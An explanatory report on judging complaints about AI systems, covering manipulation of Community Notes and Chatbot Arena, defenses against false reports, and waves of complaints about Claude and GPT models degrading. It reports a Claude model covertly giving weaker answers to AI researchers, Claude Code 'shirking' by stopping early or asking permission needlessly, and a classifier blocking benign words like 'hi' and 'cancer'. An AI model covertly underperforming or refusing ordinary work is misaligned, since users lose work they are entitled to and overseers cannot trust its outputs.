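Another option is to mix in cases whose answers the team already knows. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) calls these "golden tasks". They could be screenshots that the developer has already checked against its logs. Golden tasks would expose careless reviewers, but the skilled colluder in the example would pass unless the tasks included some of the ten targeted cases.

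### How Community Notes discounts one-sided support

On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's algorithm favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula it uses to predict how user *u* will rate note *n*:

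predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is the user's generosity, *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint on a scale derived from everyone's past ratings, and *f*ₙ is the note's slant on the same scale. *i*ₙ measures how helpful people find the note after adjusting for their viewpoints. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. To be published, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

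For a single note, this is like plotting the raters' viewpoints against their ratings and fitting a line. The slope is *f*ₙ, and the line's height at the neutral viewpoint determines *i*ₙ. Suppose *μ* is 0.17 and all raters are of average generosity. If everyone at −0.5 rates a note 1 and everyone at +0.5 rates it 0, the line has a slope of −1 and a height of 0.5 at the neutral viewpoint. Subtracting *μ* leaves 0.33, so the note fails both tests. If 80% of each side rate it 1 and the rest rate it 0, the line is flat and *i*ₙ approaches 0.63 as ratings accumulate.

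A large group of raters who share a viewpoint can do little to raise a note's score on their own. If 1,000 of them rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the algorithm mostly attributes their support to that viewpoint, because the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ.

The notes that X publishes seem good. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But X publishes only about 9% of submitted notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most of the post's audience has already seen it.

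Some of this delay comes from the protection against manipulation. The penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note, so the note heading for 0.63 would need 16 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had met the other main conditions and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day. A similar rule for AI reports would leave many true complaints waiting for someone to look at them.

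### Attacks on Community Notes

The algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so a manipulator can create accounts that appear to disagree with each other. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint, and together their viewpoints covered most of the scale. Such accounts could then all rate one target note as helpful, and the algorithm would count this as agreement between opponents.

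Fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all for prepaid phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating from an extreme account can raise a note's score by making the fitted line steeper.

The study tested only the core formula, but X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have a stake in its reputation.

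Hiding a published note appears to be much easier than getting a poor one published. Laprevotte simulated each attack on 10,000 notes, again using only the core formula.

| Established accounts under one party's control | Pending notes they could get published | Published notes they could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

The same paper proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of at least five notes X has already published. Adding this test to X's current rule would reduce the share of notes that one account could hide from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it would increase the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

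Community Notes also has a track-record filter that drops raters who agree with the algorithm's decision on fewer than two-thirds of notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the open-source code on simulated raters. The filter failed once about 12% of raters consistently gave low ratings to helpful notes, because by then those raters had shifted the consensus the filter used to judge them. When about 20% of raters targeted only notes with a particular slant, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant and left the others alone. On X, 20% of raters would be more than 200,000 people. Laprevotte's figures are much lower because hiding one note requires outvoting only the people who rated it.

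Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, try to improve on the current formula by multiplying a note's estimated quality, *i*ₙ, by a number for each rater that measures how closely their ratings follow that quality after allowing for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current formula's accuracy, and simulated coordinated attacks moved the scores less. New raters remain a problem because the formula treats them as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, and support from neutral raters counts heavily.

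CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) provides evidence from outside simulations. It describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note on one of the owner's X posts as "not helpful". X had already published the note, but it lost its "helpful" status after about 24 hours. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. It did not show how many subscribers voted, so the note might have lost its status without the request.

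X has since added a defense that asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes and blocks a note if its score from these ratings differs too much from its overall score. Using a cost model rather than data from real attacks, Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors, a manipulator would need to control 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000.

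### Whether reports of AI behavior have sides

For some complaints about AI, users do fall into opposing camps. If conservatives and progressives both say that a chatbot avoids questions about abortion, their complaints are more persuasive than the same number from one camp. Loyal users of competing products may also form camps, and a complaint about Claude is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who usually defends it.

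The pharmacy dosing complaint does not divide people into such sides. A conservative and a progressive may agree that a forged screenshot is alarming, but their agreement does not show that the pharmacy's chatbot wrote the answer in it. Bridging also needs people who have judged many of the same things, so it cannot assign a position to a parent who complains to a pharmacy only once.

Rewarding broad agreement can also work against minorities. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, points out in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that X's algorithm is designed around one main line of disagreement. Two large groups that oppose each other politically may share a prejudice against a third, and the algorithm could count that prejudice as consensus. Such a system would probably also give low scores to the WeAudit reports that most verifiers did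 not understand.

X's random sampling would transfer to AI more easily. A developer could ask 5,000 random users whether its chatbot had recently been too flattering. If a manipulator controlled 1,000 of the chatbot's 10 million accounts, the sample would include an average of 0.5 of them. But like a developer's own tests, the sample would usually miss rare failures, so surveys are more useful for checking complaints about a model's general tone.

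### Defenses and their costs to honest reporters

Most other defenses make false reports more expensive or easier to catch, and each also affects honest reporters.

| Defense | What it mainly stops | Cost to honest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One person opening hundreds of accounts | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion of people without the right phone or document |
| Rate limit | One account filing hundreds of reports | Delays for researchers who find many faults |
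| Refundable deposit | Mass filing on the slim chance of a reward | The risk of losing money when nobody can confirm a true report |
| Timing and text analysis | Copied reports, and accounts that act together | Suspicion of people who met the same fault on the same day |
| Random audit | Invented conversations | A stranger reading a private conversation |

How well identity checks deter false reports depends on the price of an account. If each of the 100 false reports about model A needed its own phone-verified account, at $3 per account, the reports would cost $300, which would stop someone doing it for fun but not a competitor. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends logins for Chatbot Arena because honest visitors usually already have an email address or phone number, but notes that people may use the site differently once they are no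 longer anonymous.

The same paper suggests basing rate limits on ordinary use, for example on the median, although about half of honest users would then reach the limit. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first would take 206,000 prompts, which at a limit of 100 per account would require 2,060 accounts, or about $6,200 at $3 each. A rate limit has no effect on a brigade of real people, who need to file only one report each.

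There seems to be no published trial of deposits for reports of AI behavior. In the earlier bug bounty example, a $1 deposit on each of the 1,000 machine-written reports, lost if the report was invalid, would turn the $300 profit into a loss of about $700. But a competitor who filed 100 false reports would lose only another $100. A deposit large enough to deter the competitor would also deter the parent, who may be right about the chatbot but unable to prove it.

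*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also tested whether voting patterns can be used to detect a manipulator. Its detector identified a simulated manipulator who voted at random when the target model did not appear, but missed one who voted according to the public ranking in those contests. The site could catch the second manipulator by publishing slightly altered rankings and looking for votes that match them, though honest visitors would then see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues point out that spreading votes over many accounts weakens this kind of detection.

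When false reports are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags genuine ones. Suppose a company receives 10,000 genuine reports and 100 false ones, and its detector flags 90% of the false reports and 5% of the genuine ones. The detector will flag 90 false reports and 500 genuine ones, so about 85% of the flagged reports are genuine. The company would therefore do better to check flagged reports than to delete them.

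Random audits look the most promising for behavior reports, because logs can show whether a conversation took place. Suppose model A's developer randomly selects 50 of the 130 delusion reports, checks them against its logs, and confirms 12. It would estimate that about 31 of the 130 are genuine, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 49. Counting only those 31 would give a PRR of about 5.2, or between 3.2 and 8.0 allowing for sampling error. This assumes that nearly all the other reports in the table are genuine, so the team should also audit a sample of those.

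The team can do an audit without identifying the campaign or knowing anything about the reporters. If each check took an hour, the audit would take one person a little over a week. But only the developer or someone else with access to its logs can do it, and missing logs would make some true reports look false. A bad answer that someone spent all day provoking would also appear in the logs, so the auditor should record what led up to each answer.

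### Anonymous and first-time reporters

Weighting reports by track record only works if people keep the same identity. *WorkerRep* (2020), which proposes a reputation system for crowd workers, describes a "re-entry attack", in which someone with a bad reputation abandons that identity and returns under a new one. If newcomers have the same influence as established reporters, anyone can escape a bad record this way. That is a good reason to give newcomers little weight, but most victims will be newcomers. A parent whose child received the wrong dose has probably never reported a chatbot before, and a whistleblower may create an account for a single report.

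A pseudonym can hide a reporter's name while preserving their track record, but someone still has to stop one person from creating 100 pseudonyms. *AVeCQ* (2023) lets crowd workers prove cryptographically that they meet a quality requirement while remaining anonymous. It relies on a trusted registration authority to prevent Sybil accounts (multiple accounts controlled by one person). An employee reporting their own company might not trust any such authority, particularly if a court could order it to reveal names.

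Records can also be dangerous if they leak. The Oversight Board warned that data about who writes or rates notes could reveal people's political opinions and expose them to retaliation. Meta says it keeps contributor accounts separate from user profiles, but the Board wanted it to test those protections against simulated attackers before expanding into repressive countries. A history of complaints to an AI developer could be just as revealing, since it might mention an illness, an employer or a conversation about suicide.

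Developers can avoid much of this conflict by judging the evidence before the person. If a first-time reporter supplies a session identifier, software can check whether the conversation exists and contains the reported answer, so the reporter's record hardly matters. The developer may still be able to link the session to an account, so this method protects the reporter from outsiders more than from the developer. A whistleblower with an internal memo has no session to supply and needs someone to examine the memo confidentially.

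For reports without such evidence, a team could reserve some of its checks for newcomers. Suppose it can check 50 reports a week and reserves ten of those checks for a newcomer queue with 100 genuine reports and 900 false ones. It would find about one genuine report a week, so an urgent complaint could still wait months behind false reports. Asking newcomers for a session identifier, without requiring one, would help the team find many of the genuine reports sooner.

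### A trial of a defense

Most of the evidence above comes from simulations in which the same researchers designed both the attack and the test. A better trial would use a copy of a real reporting queue, containing reports that the developer has confirmed against its logs. Independent teams would add false reports, with budgets of, say, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The teams would know how the defense works and could change tactics when their reports were caught. The triage staff would not know which reports were false.

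The researchers would run the queue with and without the defense. They should assign whole campaigns to one version or the other, because randomly assigning individual reports would split each campaign between the two versions and make it harder to detect. They would measure how much a team had to spend to change a decision, such as by raising a harmless model's PRR above the level that triggers an inquiry or by hiding a real signal. They would also count how many hours staff worked and how many genuine reports the defense rejected or delayed.

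The trial should count honest first-time reports separately, since a defense could protect the total from coordinated reporting while rejecting most of these reports. If one version rejected 10% of them and the other 5%, the trial would need about 430 such reports in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

The result would be the price of manipulation, which the team could compare with what a manipulator stands to gain. A defense that raised the price from $300 to $3,000 might be enough for a local pharmacy's complaint form, but it would do little to protect a leaderboard that people bet on.

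## Whether a wave of complaints shows that a model has changed

Thousands of people can complain about a chatbot at once without anyone organizing them. The most common such complaint is that the model has become worse. Sometimes the developer has changed something, perhaps by accident. But users can also complain when the model hasn't changed, because they have become harder to please or started giving it more difficult work.

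### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes after release, and many people attributed the complaints to a fading "wow effect", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published tests of the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing from 52% to 10%.

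Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that every number in the first test was prime. They tried composite numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite, so neither could really do the task. Much of the June version's code failed because it had formatting marks around it, which the test counted as errors. The tests showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, which could break a customer's software, but not that it had lost an ability.

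*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that a model can change while its name stays the same. A complaint that a model has got worse is therefore never absurd, even when the developer has announced no change.

### Anthropic's bugs in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests among servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests (InfoQ, 2025).

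Two more faults appeared in late August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted Claude's output, for instance by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. The second fault, a compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks and could make the software skip the most probable next word.

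The Decoder dates most of the complaints to late August and after. So a fault affecting one request in 125 had gone on for about three weeks without causing a large wave of complaints. When the wave came, users' experiences differed widely, partly because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message, and many of the others could truthfully reply that Claude worked as well as ever.

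Anthropic's postmortem gives several reasons the company was slow to find the bugs. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The overlapping bugs also produced what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Staff did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the change they had made that day.

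The company's first public answer was incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, announced on September 9 that the company had fixed two bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 and was still investigating Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anyone who had dismissed the remaining complaints after the first notice would have been wrong about both Opus models.

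Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling Claude or substituting a cheaper version. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand and said bugs alone had caused the problems. Outsiders can't check this, but the bugs are enough to explain the timing.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code, in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

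| Change | In effect | Who could notice it | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Claude seems less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who left a session idle for over an hour | Claude is forgetful and repeats itself |
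| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Claude writes worse code |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately traded some intelligence for speed by lowering Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a higher effort setting lets it write more. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Soon after the switch, users began saying that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default.

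The second change was meant to save money and time when someone resumed an old session. Claude Code should have cleared the old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated clearing also made Anthropic's servers reprocess text they would normally have had in storage. The company believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The seemingly unrelated complaints about forgetfulness and usage limits therefore probably had the same cause.

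The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in most final answers. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's hidden instructions to see what each one did, and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in scores.

A programmer who had set effort to high and never took a break would not have encountered the first two faults. A colleague who took a long lunch could have returned to an assistant that had lost earlier context. Neither had reason to doubt their own experience, and a survey of the whole office would have found a vague, inconsistent decline.

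Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the problems. Many employees used different builds from the public's. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's servers made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Finding the cause took more than a week. If Anthropic had counted only the reports it could reproduce, it would have dismissed many true ones.

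Anthropic's public statements lagged behind the investigation. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, as of April 14, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had told users that Anthropic lowered the default because people thought Claude was using too many tokens (the units of text that models process), and that a pop-up had announced the change. Many users said they had not been told clearly. By the time of the postmortem, Anthropic was calling the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". It reset every subscriber's usage limits and said the fixes were possible because of people who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

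*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the admission did not satisfy everyone, and that many users believed Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that computing power was limited but denied degrading its models on purpose. The rationing theory is plausible, since lower effort and shorter answers both use less computing power, but nobody outside Anthropic has shown that saving computing power was the motive.

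Some complaints continued after the fixes. One user told Anthropic on X that Claude Code had been "barely usable" in the previous couple of days, although the company had undone the last of the three changes by April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who found that instructions to be brief were still in place after the announced fix. Other people may not have updated the program, or may have begun to blame ordinary mistakes on a fault they had read about.

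Outside measurements did not settle the matter. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These differences are small and concern different models, so they provide almost no evidence about whether one product declined during March. Dave Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec reported a much larger effect, a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security issues and completion rates, and is hard to interpret without knowing whether the tasks stayed the same.

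### An AMD director's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file).

Laurenzo found that Claude had gone from studying a project before changing it to editing almost immediately. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before an edit to 2. A script for detecting signs of shirking, such as stopping early or asking for permission needlessly, found none before March 8 and about ten a day from then through the end of the month. Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February.

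The post attracted more than 2,200 reactions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Reactions, like reposts, add little evidence by themselves.

Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the estimate of how much Claude reasoned. In February, Anthropic started hiding Claude's reasoning from users, so the session files on their computers no longer contained the raw text. An analyst could easily mistake this for a drop in reasoning. Cherny agreed that two changes had affected how long Claude reasoned. Opus 4.6 began adjusting its own amount of reasoning on February 9, and the default effort level fell in early March.

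This is a good objection to the 67% figure but a weak one to the finding about code reads, because hiding Claude's reasoning would not remove file reads from a count of its actions.

Someone who identified themselves as the report's author replied that the problem persisted at maximum effort and with the new thinking mode turned off. They also accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning according to demand. Session files might show that Claude reasoned less at busy times of day, but they could not show why.

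The analysis had other weaknesses. All the sessions came from one working environment and did not repeat a fixed set of tasks. Laurenzo described the work as very consistent, but a harder stage of the project could still have changed how often Claude read files. The script's count of zero before March 8 is meaningful only if the script was already running. A commenter also noticed that the report was credited to Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the analysis less reliable if Claude could no longer think properly.

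InfoQ judges that the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. The deletion bug appeared only about a week before Laurenzo's post, the instruction to write less came two weeks after it, and the decline she described began before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The February change to adaptive thinking fits the timing better, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause, and Laurenzo said turning it off did not help. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently in these sessions, though Anthropic's postmortem explains only part of the difference.

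Few users could have repeated the analysis, because Claude Code deletes old session files by default. The report's author put the limit at 20 days and said that anyone who had not changed it "has only memories to go off of".

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The complaints about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned both a deliberate safeguard and an apparent error. The safeguard was the covert limit on AI research that Goldman reported. Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. According to WhyOps, it affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and decided to make the safeguard visible.

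This complaint was correct, but users had learned of the limit from the system card, not from Claude's answers. Without that disclosure, an affected researcher would have seen the kind of mediocre answer every model sometimes gives, and most other users would have noticed nothing.

*Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes an error in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. A developer typed "hi" in Claude Code, received a greeting, and then found that the classifier had moved the conversation to an older model. Several other users reproduced this. An immunology professor found that the word "cancer" set off a biosafety warning. Anyone could check these reports by typing the same word and seeing the switch, so they didn't need a wave of complaints to support them.

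No comparable explanation seems to exist for the complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finding that a bug or a safeguard caused them, or that the model was unchanged. Its notice for September 3, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), concerns a disruption of about two hours. Failed requests are not evidence that the answers people received had become worse. The complaints have therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

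OpenAI has confirmed short-lived faults in other models. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in May, the head of OpenAI's coding tool Codex acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in the tool over the previous 48 hours. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that on August 14, some customers received incomplete or malformed answers from GPT-5.6 Terra for about ten and a half hours.

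By November, people were complaining about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had openly released as a new version. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback was negative and considered the model very intelligent but poor at working out what users wanted. Sam Altman acknowledged "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

micjm (2026), in *OpenAI may be in cost control mode*, compared the new models with competitors on the same tasks and found that they had become outliers in how little they reasoned. micjm suspects OpenAI of cutting costs, although Altman had advertised the models as "very token-efficient". Nobody disputes that the model changed. Users disagree about whether it changed for the better, and that depends on what they want from it.

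### How complaints can grow without a change

The best evidence that people become harder to please comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters can pick the better of two answers or say that both are bad. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs with many votes in both years.

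Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions explain little of this, since harshness still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy questions in English. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that favored one answer stayed the same.

A simple model of voting fits both results. Suppose a voter accepts an answer only if its quality reaches some threshold *r*. As voters get used to better AI, *r* rises, so they reject both answers more often. But *r* doesn't affect which of two answers a voter considers better, so the ranking stays the same.

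The study identifies voters by internet address, which several people may share, and it measures votes rather than public complaints. The slow drift the study describes, an increase of less than two points a month, could leave users of an unchanged model much less satisfied after a year, but it wouldn't cause an uproar within a week. A sudden jump in complaints is therefore better evidence of a change than a gradual rise.

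Users' work can also get harder. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared a model trained on earlier prompts with one trained on prompts from the period of the test. As users' prompts drifted from the earlier ones, the older model lost to the newer one more often, although it had not changed. A programmer's project also grows from week to week, and conversations about it may get longer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation even when the tasks got no harder.

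Chance and memory can also produce complaints when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a million people each give a model 20 tasks a week, and every task has a 10% chance of failing. The average person sees two failures, but about 11,000 people see six or more. If they remember the previous week as normal, they can honestly report that the model suddenly started failing at least three times as often. People who had an unusually good week have much less reason to post.

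Reports that imitate earlier complaints are harder to separate from reports that really confirm them. In the Hacker News discussion with bcherny, one user said Claude kept suggesting they stop for the night. They had assumed this was because they had mentioned a deadline, but after reading the AMD script's list of suspicious phrases, they saw it as part of the general decline. Others reported the same decline when they used Claude through other companies' tools, such as Copilot, although Anthropic says its three changes did not affect developers' direct access to the models. Either Anthropic's explanation is incomplete, or other people's complaints had led some of these users to see a decline that was not there.

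Another commenter had not known about the lower effort setting "until the quality of output nosedived". Because this person noticed the effect before learning about a real cause, imitation is a poorer explanation. Critics should be equally careful with psychological theories. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) included habituation among the possible reasons for the complaints about Claude on April 16, a week before Anthropic published its three causes.

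### Test sets, version labels and logs

A fixed test set removes users' changing standards and tasks from the comparison. Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 questions every day, and the number of correct answers falls from 800 to 770. Two unrelated samples of that size would differ by chance by at least this much about 10% of the time.

Comparing the answers question by question is more informative. If 40 answers changed from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in 10,000 tries. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a statistical method for detecting degradation.

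But the test has to pass through whatever is broken. The following table applies three possible checks to the Anthropic cases.

| Fault | Daily test that calls the model directly | Daily test through Claude Code | Version label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Likely to miss it at 0.8% of requests, could catch it at 16% | The same | The model's name stayed the same |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | Misses it | Can catch it if the tester keeps the default | Anthropic says its release notes listed it |
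| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | Misses it | Misses it unless the tester pauses for over an hour | Shows which version contains the fix |
| Instruction to write less, 2026 | Misses it | Can catch it with enough suitable questions | Shows which version contains the fix |

The routing error, at 0.8%, would have affected about eight of the 1,000 daily questions. If it made half of those answers wrong, the score would have dropped by 0.4 points, too little for anyone to notice. A test can also mislead if its questions are poorly chosen, as the 2023 test that used only prime numbers did.

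Version labels help users find out when something changed. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 model names from their comparison because the model behind each name could change. Users of Claude Code can check which version they have and look it up in Anthropic's *Changelog*. But users can't detect a server fault from a version label, or tell from the release notes whether a change made the product better or worse.

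Logs cover real work, including the long sessions and awkward pauses that test sets usually leave out, but that work changes along with the model. A team could address this by saving tasks from January and rerunning them in March on the original project files. The developer can also examine the sessions that users complain about. Cherny asked people on Hacker News to report bad sessions through Claude Code and post the identifiers, and one user promptly posted five.

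Developers could also check whether their users' standards have changed. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the general rise in harshness, then subtracted it from the votes on each model. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could similarly mix answers from an old, fixed model into blind ratings of its current one. If both models' ratings fall together, the raters have probably changed, but if only the current model's fall, the developer should look for a fault.

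### Confirmed cases and the missing base rate

In both Anthropic cases, users noticed real faults that the company's tests had missed, as ChatGPT users did with sycophancy in 2025. This is a reason to investigate complaints before anyone can reproduce them. Users' explanations for the faults were much less reliable. Many people looked for one cause, usually a deliberate reduction in quality, but Anthropic found several bugs and badly chosen settings.

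These cases are famous partly because the developer confirmed a fault, so they don't show that mass complaints are usually right. A company that investigates and finds nothing has little reason to publish a detailed postmortem, and a wave of complaints that ends without an explanation is easy to forget. The Decoder mentions similar complaints from August 2024, which get much less attention now.

Suppose there are 40 waves of complaints in a year, and only four follow a real decline. If the developers confirm those four and everyone forgets the rest, users will seem to have been right every time, although they were right only 10% of the time. If 30 of the 40 waves followed a real decline but developers confirmed only four, the public record would look the same.

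Counting complaints does not show whether a model has changed. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classifies the risks that users report and lists "performance degradation over time" with a share of 1.83%, but that figure does not measure how often those reports are right.

To estimate how often a wave of complaints coincides with a real change in a model, researchers would have to define a wave in advance, for example as a week in which complaints about the model double. After every wave, they would run the same test through the product that people were complaining about, and publish the result even if nothing had changed. They would also have to run the test in quiet weeks, to find out how often a model gets worse without causing a wave.

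## Who should rule on a disputed report

After Anthropic blamed three product changes for Claude Code's decline, many users still believed that it was rationing computing power. Anthropic had investigated the complaints, ruled on them and held most of the evidence, so users who distrusted the ruling had nobody to appeal to. An adjudicator is whoever rules on whether a disputed report is valid. For reports of AI behavior, the adjudicator is nearly always the developer, but it could also be an independent panel, a regulator or a crowd of users.

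| Adjudicator | Evidence available | Interest in the result | Power over a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own logs, old versions and hidden instructions | A valid report costs it money and reputation | Can fix it |
| Independent panel | Whatever the developer hands over | Depends on who pays the panel | Can publish a ruling, which may not bind anyone |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Political pressure and limited staff | Can fine or restrict the company |
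| Crowd | Whatever the reporter makes public | Loyalty to a product or a cause | Can draw attention to it |

The developer should probably rule first, since it can check most reports fastest, with a panel to hear appeals and a regulator able to make the developer hand over its logs. A crowd can help judge whether an answer is offensive, but it can't tell whether a private conversation took place. Even for public posts, it's unclear how well crowds judge. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* reports that the Oversight Board thought Meta had switched "hastily" from professional fact checkers to user-written notes, and told Meta to study how well the notes work.

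### How a developer can dismiss a report

A developer that accepts a report may have to pay a bounty, repair a product and give evidence to someone who is suing it, but it can reject the report in one line. The usual reasons for rejection are often correct, so it is hard to tell when a developer is using them as excuses. The examples below concern the pharmacy chatbot.

| Reply | A fair use | An excuse | What the reporter should get |
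|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | The complaint is about a late delivery | The form covers only security, and no other form covers wrong doses | The name of a channel that does cover it |
| Duplicate | Staff are already fixing the same error | The earlier report has sat unread for a year | The earlier report's date and status |
| Intended behavior | The chatbot refused to recommend an opioid | The company wrote the policy after the report arrived | The policy and its date |
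| Within the normal error rate | The chatbot misspelled a drug's name once in 10,000 answers | Nobody has measured the rate | The rate and how the company measured it |

The replies can also combine so that nobody works on a flaw that many people have reported. For example, the pharmacy might close the first report as out of scope and the next 19 as duplicates of the first.

"Intended behavior" is the hardest reply to challenge. If a researcher had reported the poor answers caused by Claude Fable 5's covert limit on AI research, Anthropic could have accurately replied that the model was working as designed. Anthropic changed course because people objected to the design, and an adjudicator who asked only what the developer intended could not have raised that objection.

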